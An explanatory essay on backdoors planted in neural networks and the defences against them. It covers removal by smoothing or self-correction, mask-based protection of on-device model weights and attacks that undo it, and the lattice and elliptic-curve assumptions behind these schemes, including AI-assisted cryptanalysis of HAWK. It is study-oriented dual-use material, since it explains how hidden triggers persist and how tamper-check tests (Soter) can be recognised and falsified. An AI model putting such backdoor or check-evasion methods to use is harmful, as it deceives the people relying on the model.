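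The theorem assumes that the defender has enough labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. Getting these examples may be the hardest part of the defence. The theorem does not apply to the cosine backdoor because the backdoor's secret enters through the random numbers.

### Removing what nobody can detect

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The simplest method to try is training the delivered model further, but the signature trigger usually survives this. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the cosine backdoor can be made to survive. Retraining only the output weights wouldn't remove it, because the cosines flip whatever those weights are. Retraining the hidden layer might, by moving the gᵢ out of their thin layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tests the backdoors in modern image classifiers against further training and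 the removal of neurons, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the results as showing robustness to several such defences.

Another method is *smoothing*, which leaves the model alone and changes how the customer uses it. In place of h(x), she takes the average of h(x + t) over many random noise vectors t, whose coordinates have standard deviation σ. If h always lies between −1 and 1, the smoothed answers for two inputs x and y differ by at most

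(e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and e√2 is about 3.8. This holds for any h, even a malicious one, so a small enough trigger can't change the answer much.

The customer has to know roughly how large the trigger is, because the formula requires σ to be about 15 times that size to keep the trigger's effect below ¼. More noise also makes ordinary answers worse, by an amount that depends on how quickly the correct answer changes with the input. If the supplier knows σ, she can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would also let a signature trigger survive some noise.

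Smoothing looks unpromising against the cosine backdoor because the noise would ruin the classifier long before it was strong enough to hide a shift as large as the key. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, the ten-coordinate key has a length of about 6.3. Noise with σ = 0.1 in each of the 64 coordinates already shifts the phase of a typical cosine by 0.8 of a full turn, which scrambles the answers to ordinary inputs as well.

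Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input fails if a supplier targeting that input also makes the model wrong on everything near it. Every copy then gets a wrong answer, so the average is wrong too, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan raise this objection in their 2024 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them. Their own method works out the answer from the model's answers at random points, which can be far from the suspicious input.

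Suppose the correct answer is 3x + 2, and a backdoor makes the model wrong at x = 10. The customer queries the model at two random points, 4 and 6, and gets 14 and 20. The straight line through these answers gives 32 at x = 10, whatever the model returns there. When the input has many variables, she picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input so that each is distributed like an ordinary input. An accurate model is probably right at both. She repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

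The method needs only queries and no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. Fitting a linear rule from scratch takes at least about n labelled examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ at the suspicious input, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 784 input variables, even errors of 0.0001 would be too large to guarantee an error of at most 1. If the noise in the true labels is random rather than malicious, a refined version magnifies errors less and prevents the supplier from pushing the average answer in either direction.

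The 2024 paper extends the approach to polynomials, where the errors grow much faster. It also gives a method for producing a whole clean model when the correct answers depend mainly on a few simple patterns in the input bits, as in a shallow decision tree. That method uses queries to find the patterns, then remeasures their importance on fresh data.

These guarantees don't depend on how well the supplier hid the backdoor, so they would also hold for a model protected by obfuscation. The customer can check the model's average accuracy on a sample of her own. The guarantees also assume that the correct answers closely follow a linear, polynomial or similarly simple rule. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs do.

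## What is lost when the key leaks?

Even a key that attackers cannot recover by sending queries can leak through a stolen laptop, a careless employee or the model's own file. The damage depends on which secret leaks and what the design uses it for.

A thief who copies a model with a signature trigger gets the verification key, which can't be used to create signatures, but not the signing key. The signing key can stay on a machine that never runs the model. If it leaks, whoever has it can trigger every copy of the model on any input. The original holder can't revoke the leaked key, because each copy checks signatures against the verification key in its own file.

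A symmetric design uses the same key for every operation. A thief who copies the AES network's weights therefore also gets its key, unless separate hardware holds the key and does the calculations that use it. Likewise, anyone who has the secret key for detecting a text watermark can also forge the watermark.

| What leaks | What the attacker can then do |
|---|---|
| Verification key of a signature trigger | Find, delete or replace the check, but not pass it |
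| Signing key | Trigger every copy on any input |
| One input with a signature trigger | Send the same input again |
| One input doctored with the additive lattice key, plus the original | Subtract to get the key, then flip the answer on nearly any input |
| Cipher key stored in the weights | Encrypt and decrypt whatever the owner can |
| Key of a text watermark | Detect the watermark, forge it, and check whether edits have removed it |
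| Secret pixel order | Attack the classifier as if it had no key |

A leak can even leave the defender worse off than having no key, as with the secret mask in the Anagram intrusion detector.

### Models on other people's devices

A company that ships a model to phones or laptops gives every customer the model file. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 survey of three app stores in which 34% to 76% of the models had no protection. It sorts attacks on such models by where the attacker gets in: the app's files, the device's memory, the communication between its components, or the model's answers.

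Encrypting the file stops the first kind of attack, but the device has to decrypt the model to run it. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of the chip whose memory even the device's owner can't read. It can hold the key, but it is often too small and slow to run the model. On many phones it has only 16 to 64 megabytes of memory, while a single weight matrix in the language model LLaMA-3 8B can take 224 megabytes.

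Many systems therefore split the work. The protected part stores the secrets and does the light calculations. The ordinary graphics processor (GPU), where the attacker can read everything, does the large multiplications with scrambled weights.

### Masking a multiplication

If a layer's weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (5, 3), the layer should return xW = (12, 7) for the input x = (1, 2).

The protected part first scrambles the weights by multiplying the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swapping the two columns. The GPU receives the resulting matrix, with rows (2, 6) and (6, 15). The protected part also picks a random mask, here (4, 1), to add to the input.

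| Step | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the mask to the input | Protected part | (5, 3) |
| Multiply by the scrambled weights | GPU | (28, 75) |
| Subtract the mask's effect, (14, 39) | Protected part | (14, 36) |
| Swap back, then divide by 3 and 2 | Protected part | (12, 7) |

The mask's effect is what the GPU would return for the mask alone. Subtracting it works because the multiplication is linear.

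TransLinkGuard, a 2024 system, uses such a mask to hide a secret shuffle. Its protected part shuffles the numbers to match weights whose rows are in a secret order. Without a mask, anyone could work out the shuffle by comparing the numbers before and after. The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, so a uniformly random mask makes every possible result equally likely, whatever the input was. This is a one-time pad, which is perfectly secure if the system never reuses a mask.

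But computing a new mask's effect takes a full multiplication by the weights, which is the work the protected part was meant to hand over. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that with fresh masks, a user of LLaMA-3 8B waited 187 seconds for the first token of an answer.

### Ten masks, used again and again

The shortcut is to prepare a set of masks, usually about ten, and their effects in advance. For each query, the protected part adds the masks together in new random proportions and combines their stored effects in the same proportions. This avoids the large multiplication and cuts the wait to 3.61 seconds.

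Each mask now looks new, but it isn't random enough. Ten random choices determine all 14,336 numbers in a mask for this layer of LLaMA-3 8B.

Suppose there is only one stored mask, with three numbers. The attacker controls everything outside the protected part, so she can send it any input. She sends (0, 0, 0) and gets back the shuffled mask alone, (3, 6, 12), so every shuffled mask must be a multiple of (1, 2, 4). She then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (5, 11, 20). Subtracting 1 gives a multiple of (1, 2, 4) only if she subtracts it from the second number, which leaves (5, 10, 20). So the shuffle moves the first number to second place. With a fresh mask, (5, 11, 20) would have been equally likely whatever she sent.

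With ten stored masks, she needs about ten queries to learn which masks are possible, then one for each number in the input. Saini and colleagues report these costs for recovering one layer's shuffle:

| Model | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At that rate, the attacker would need a little over three hours for all 32 layers of the smallest model. Each layer has a second shuffle, which she recovers in the same way, and she can then put the weights back in order. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the protected part.

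Storing more masks lengthens the attack only in proportion to their number, and a 128-megabyte protected memory holds at most 56 per layer. Using a random subset of the masks each time doesn't help either, because the attacker collects more samples.

The researchers ran the attack on their own simulation. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need a fixed set of masks to run at a useful speed, but they don't show that its designers used one. The evidence is more direct for Soter. To catch tampering, Soter mixes the GPU's work with test inputs whose correct answers are already known, and by design it builds every test from the same ten secret vectors. An attacker who watches enough batches can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

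In Nayan and colleagues' scheme for classifying model extraction attacks, the attack on TransLinkGuard is communication-based because it relies on what crosses the boundary of the protected part. The attack on Soter uses the same boundary, but the scheme doesn't cover it because its goal is to cause wrong answers, not to extract the model.

### A claim of perfect secrecy

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that needs the protected part only at the start and end of each query. It multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices, turning W₁ into Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁ and W₂ into Q₁⁻¹W₂Q₂. The Q₁ from the first layer cancels the Q₁⁻¹ in the second, so the GPU can run the whole network without stopping to remove masks. Queries take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected model.

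Mao and colleagues aim to stop attacks through the device's memory and communication, and do not address attacks that use only the model's answers. They claim that everything visible on the GPU has zero *mutual information* with the weights. This would mean that an attacker learns nothing about the weights from it, even with unlimited computing power. One of their theorems extends the claim to any polynomial number of queries with inputs the attacker chooses.

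The theorem assumes a fresh random mask T on the input for every query. Amulet can afford this because only the first layer needs T's effect, which the protected part can calculate while the device is idle. The attack on reused masks therefore doesn't carry over. But the matrices that hide the weights stay the same from query to query, and T disappears after the first layer. The GPU adds T's effect back in and obtains

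P(X − T)W₁Q₁ + PTW₁Q₁ = PXW₁Q₁,

where X is the attacker's input and P is another secret matrix. The proof considers only X = 0, "without loss of generality". That is the one input for which PXW₁Q₁ is always zero and reveals nothing.

Suppose the first layer is a single neuron with weights 3 and 1, so that P and Q₁ are secret numbers p and q. The input (1, 0) gives 3pq and (0, 1) gives pq. If p stays the same, as it does in the theorem, the attacker can divide the first output by the second and learn that the first weight is three times the second. The system as described picks a new p for each query, so this division no longer reveals the ratio. But the input (1, −3) still gives zero, whatever p and q are.

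The proof is also flawed because it relies on the claim that any weights could have produced the scrambled ones, whereas perfect secrecy requires all weights to be equally likely to have produced them. With a single weight w, the scrambled value is w multiplied by one random number between −1 and 1 and divided by another. If w is 1, the result is between −1 and 1 half the time. If w is 100, this happens only 0.5% of the time, so a small scrambled value is evidence of a small weight.

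A more useful leak comes from the ReLU layers. The GPU applies ReLU to numbers that Amulet has shuffled and multiplied by random factors. These factors have to be positive, or ReLU would give the wrong result, so every number keeps its sign. An attacker can count the positive numbers to learn how many neurons in the layer are on. She can then vary her input until the count changes, which shows that a neuron has switched on or off. The extraction attacks on ReLU networks start from the inputs where this happens.

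These leaks follow from Amulet's own equations and contradict the claim that no information leaks. Stealing a working model would take further steps.

### Why changing the masks can help the attacker

Designers can also hide weights by adding a mask matrix to them. A completely random mask would hide them well, but removing its effect would again take a full matrix multiplication. Designers therefore use masks with a simple structure, and attackers look for that structure.

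ArrowCloak, from 2025, adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column of a weight matrix, then shuffles the columns. Its designers argued that recovering the weights was a learning with errors (LWE) problem. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, point out that this argument only rewrites the recovery problem as LWE. To show that recovery is as hard as LWE, a reduction would have to turn any LWE problem into a recovery problem.

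The shared vector also stands out because it is the strongest pattern across the columns. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the scrambled weights, remove it, and match what remains to the public model that the owner started from when training the protected one. In each of six tests, they restored at least 99.92% of the columns to their original order without sending any queries. For the language model BERT, the attack took about 12 seconds, and the copy gave the same answer as the original 99.54% of the time.

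Using 512 secret vectors instead of one reduced that agreement to 48%, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. But to remove 512 masks, the protected part must do about as much arithmetic as it would to run those layers itself.

Several systems also rotate their keys, scrambling the same weights with new masks every few queries. This limits what one leaked mask reveals, but it gives the attacker several scrambled versions of the same matrix. If two versions are W + L₁ and W + L₂, subtracting them cancels the weights and leaves L₁ − L₂, which exposes the structure of the masks.

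In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this into an attack that also handles scaling and shuffling. The attack needs four versions, a similar public model and less than 1% of the training data. Against a combination of all the masks they studied, the copies averaged 89.97% accuracy over ten tests. An attacker with the true weights would have reached 91.11%, and one with only the public model and the same data would have reached 62.51%. Zhou, Li and colleagues also propose stronger masks that reduce the attack's accuracy to about 62.51%, but they haven't adapted the attack to these masks.

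### What a new key can repair

Replacing a leaked secret works well when it protects only future messages. If a service's password leaks, the owner changes it on the server and the old one stops working. The owner can't disable a leaked key this way for a model on a customer's device. A new signing key, for example, protects only copies with the new verification key, and anyone who kept an old copy can still trigger it with the leaked key.

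Giving each customer a different key limits some of the damage, because the owner can see whose key leaked and stop serving that customer. But if every copy contains the same model, a thief needs to unlock only one copy. Customers who pool their files also get several scrambled versions of the same weights, much as they would if the owner had rotated the masks.

Hardware can stop an attacker from extracting a key, but she can still use the key by sending queries to the hardware. The attack on reused masks works even if the trusted execution environment is perfect and never reveals its memory, because the environment answers whatever the attacker sends. Limiting queries would slow her down, though Saini and colleagues note that it wouldn't fix the flaw.

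They suggest having a trusted server send the device single-use masks, together with their effects. For LLaMA-3 8B, the server would send about 2.4 megabytes per token, or 1.2 gigabytes for a 500-token answer, and the model would no longer work offline. A protected GPU would avoid the problem by running the whole model where the attacker can't see it, but Liu and colleagues write that mature support is largely limited to recent Nvidia server chips.

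Changing the key does not protect weights that someone has already copied in unobfuscated form. Those weights may also help the thief recover the next version of the model. The attacks on ArrowCloak and on rotated masks both need a known model similar to the protected one. If the owner makes the new model by training the old one further, the leaked weights can serve as that known model, even if the old model was never public.

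## How firm are the elliptic-curve and lattice assumptions?

Even a key that stays secret fails if someone solves the mathematical problem that protects it. The signature trigger doesn't depend on one particular problem, because it works with any secure signature scheme. Ngo and colleagues tried it with an elliptic-curve scheme, Ed25519, and a lattice scheme, Dilithium2. The cosine backdoor depends on lattice problems, so it fails if those turn out to be easy.

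### Adding points on a curve

An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use it, is a finite set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. A tiny example is the set of solutions to y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. Adding P = (5, 1) to itself gives 2P = (6, 3), adding P again gives 3P = (10, 6), and the sequence repeats after 19 steps. The secret key is a whole number k, and the public key is the point Q = kP. Finding k from P and Q is the *discrete logarithm* problem.

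Computing kP is fast even when k has 256 bits, because repeated doubling reaches large multiples quickly. To recover k from P and Q = kP, the best known method on a well-chosen curve computes random combinations aP + bQ until two are equal. If aP + bQ = cP + dQ, then k = (a − c)/(d − b), modulo the number of points. With N points, a match becomes likely after about √N combinations, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday.

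A 256-bit curve therefore takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, not 2²⁵⁶. A machine doing 10¹⁸ additions a second would need about ten trillion years. No one has proved that a faster method is impossible. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that too few people have studied any of the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain.

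### What a quantum computer would change

Shor's algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently on a large quantum computer. The problem is to find k given the points P and Q = kP. The value of aP + bQ stays the same when a increases by k and b decreases by 1. The algorithm evaluates this expression on a superposition of all pairs (a, b) and uses interference to find the repeating pattern, which gives k. The work grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so doubling the length makes the attack only about eight times as long.

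No existing quantum computer can break a real elliptic-curve key. Estimates of the physical qubits needed to break 2048-bit RSA, which is also vulnerable to Shor's algorithm, range from about 100,000 to a million, and estimates for a 256-bit curve are generally lower. Current machines have around a thousand qubits, which make too many errors.

An Ed25519 trigger planted today could fail later if the elliptic-curve assumption is broken. Anyone who kept the model file could then compute the signing key from the verification key in the file and trigger every copy. An attacker with only query access doesn't have the verification key needed for this.

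The supplier could avoid the problem by using signatures built from hash functions, which rely on neither elliptic curves nor lattices. The shortest signatures in NIST's hash-based standard are 7,856 bytes long and would fit into the lowest bits of a 224-by-224 colour image, which hold 18,816 bytes.

### From a theorem to a number of bits

Nobody knows how to use Shor's method on lattice problems. The secret and the errors in a learning with errors (LWE) problem form an unusually short vector in a lattice that anyone can build from the equations, so attackers look for short vectors. *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual algorithms for doing this. LLL runs in polynomial time, but the vectors it finds may be exponentially longer than the shortest. BKZ finds shorter vectors by solving the problem exactly on blocks of the lattice, but its running time grows exponentially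 with the block size.

Regev's reduction shows that LWE is hard if the hardest cases of certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, and later reductions show the same for ordinary computers. These results describe hardness as the dimension n grows, and none implies that a particular n and noise level give 128-bit security.

A reduction also adds running time. Suppose it turns an attack of T steps into a lattice algorithm of n¹⁰ × T steps. For n = 1,000, the factor n¹⁰ is about 2¹⁰⁰, so a practical attack of 2⁴⁰ steps would yield a lattice algorithm of 2¹⁴⁰ steps. That may be no faster than known algorithms, so the scheme could be broken even though the theorem is true.

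Designers of encryption and signature standards therefore choose sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need. Little of this analysis has been done for the lattice backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues tested LLL against their planted key on networks with up to 50 inputs. They used κ to measure how close to zero the key brings the first layer's outputs. With 10 inputs for every 3 of these outputs, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3), where m is the number of outputs. If that trend continued to 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰. The κ in their experiment at that size was within about a factor of ten of this limit, which leaves little margin against BKZ.

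They expect rounding errors to stop LLL beyond 50 inputs, but an attacker can reduce those errors by calculating with more digits. They also leave to future work how detectable the backdoor is at specific sizes. Collins and colleagues' cosine backdoor is smaller still, with 64 inputs and a key that uses ten of them. There are only about 1.5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose those ten inputs, and each choice leaves a problem with ten unknowns.

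### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

The lattice standards save space by building their matrices from patterned 256-by-256 blocks. Each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, with the sign reversed on the number that wraps around, so one row of 256 numbers determines all 65,536. LWE with this structure is called Module-LWE. Two US standards use it, ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, the standardised form of Dilithium.

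In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits the pattern. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the release includes computer-checkable versions of the main claims. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

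n^(p(k) × log n),

where n is the block size, k is the number of blocks (the rank) and p is a polynomial.

If p(k) were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps for a block size of 256 and 2⁸¹ for 512. An attack taking 2ⁿ steps would instead go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². So for a fixed number of blocks, larger blocks add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

However, the algorithm is far slower than older attacks at the sizes in use. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack the smallest versions of both standards, so the exponent is more than 15 times the 64 in the simplified calculation. The speed-up comes from increasing n, but both standards gain strength by adding blocks while keeping n at 256. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped design the signature and cosine backdoors, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical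 way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon, and can't yet tell whether they will make the standards easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems.

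The cosine backdoor and the planted key of Bogdanov and colleagues don't rely on structured lattices. Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and its other results strengthened the theory behind them. The Dilithium2 trigger does rely on structured lattices, so a cautious supplier could also require a valid signature from a hash-based scheme. A forger would then have to break both schemes. CIRG recommends this kind of combination for encryption and signatures generally.

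Cryptographic obfuscation has fewer substitutes. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that after the release, Vitalik Buterin called for other mathematical building blocks for programmable cryptography, at least as a backup.

### The signature scheme that lost its margin

HAWK was a lattice signature scheme competing to become a US standard. Its security depends on the difficulty of the *Lattice Isomorphism Problem*, which is to find a simple description of a grid from a scrambled one. In two dimensions, the secret might be the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which can be added and subtracted to reach every point with whole-number coordinates. The public key would contain only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3. Finding arrows that match these numbers is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions.

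An *automorphism* is a symmetry of the grid, such as the quarter turn that leaves a square grid unchanged. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of the scrambled grid could reduce key recovery to a problem of at most half the size, but they didn't show how to find such a symmetry.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, working with one researcher who was not a lattice specialist. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The attack builds a new lattice from the public key, in which the symmetry appears as a shortest vector.

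| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, gives the figures for the two larger versions. Anthropic describes the attack as halving the effective key size, because HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its strength, but the exponents fell by only 28% to 41%. The attack is still far from practical against HAWK-512, but it recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. That required finding shortest vectors in 129 dimensions, so a lattice backdoor planted in a network with 64 or 100 inputs may be insecure.

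The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29, 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Longer keys would have removed HAWK's main advantage, its efficiency. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

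Longer keys may not have been enough anyway. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer if four unproved assumptions about numbers hold.

The Mythos attack on HAWK doesn't affect LWE or the adopted lattice standards. It needs a public key that lists the lengths and inner products of the secret vectors, whereas an LWE public key consists of noisy equations. Straznickas and Weis show that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST is standardising. In May 2026 NIST had named HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). LWE dates from 2005 and has had far more scrutiny. But a few days of AI work found an attack on HAWK that two years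 of review had missed, which matters for the newer assumptions behind schemes such as Diamond iO.

### Where the standard curves came from

A different suspicion about elliptic curves was that someone had chosen weak ones on purpose. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that NIST published its curves in 2000, each with a "seed" that is hashed to give some of the curve's parameters. Apparently, the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds, and Jerry Solinas generated them in 1997.

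Hashing prevents anyone from starting with a weak curve and working back to a seed, but it doesn't prevent them from trying many seeds. If the NSA knew a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and published one that produced a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) examines how much effort this kind of sabotage would take.

A backdoor would be much less plausible if the seeds came from a process that left little room to search for one that produces a weak curve. The suspicion of a backdoor never applied to Ed25519, whose curve doesn't come from an NSA seed.

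### Training transformers on noisy equations

Wenger and colleagues tried to attack LWE by training a transformer to predict the noisy result b of each equation from its known numbers **a**, for one fixed secret. They then gave it lists with a single large entry K and zeros elsewhere. If the secret has a 0 in that position, the correct result is close to 0, and if it has a 1, the result is close to K. An attacker can therefore recover the secret one entry at a time, even if the model has learned the equations only roughly.

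The attack recovered secrets of 30 to 128 entries, but only when every entry was 0 or 1 and few were 1. A secret of 128 entries with three 1s has only 341,376 possibilities, so an attacker could try them all. When the secret could contain arbitrary whole numbers, the models failed beyond two entries, even without noise. The modulus caused the difficulty, since ordinary linear regression would find the secret without it.

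Some encryption schemes use secrets that are mostly zeros, for speed, so the restriction has some basis in practice. The cosine backdoor's key is also mostly zeros when the trigger changes few inputs, but Wenger and colleagues didn't test the continuous version of LWE that the backdoor uses.

The 2023 attack reported as AI breaking Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, targeted an implementation of Kyber, not the lattice problem. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) explains that the researchers used deep learning for a *side-channel attack*, which exploits physical traces, such as timing or power use, that a device leaves while it computes.

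### Where the breaks came from

Attackers have also broken keyed models without solving the hard problem. They used fractions and rounding errors to recover keys from the neural AES networks, and they unscrambled hidden weights because designers had reused masks or made the masks' structure too simple.

None of these attacks computed a discrete logarithm, solved a hard lattice problem or broke AES itself. Even after the Mythos attack, recovering a HAWK-512 key to forge a signature would take about 2¹⁰⁸ operations, while copying Ngo and colleagues' trigger takes one recorded image.
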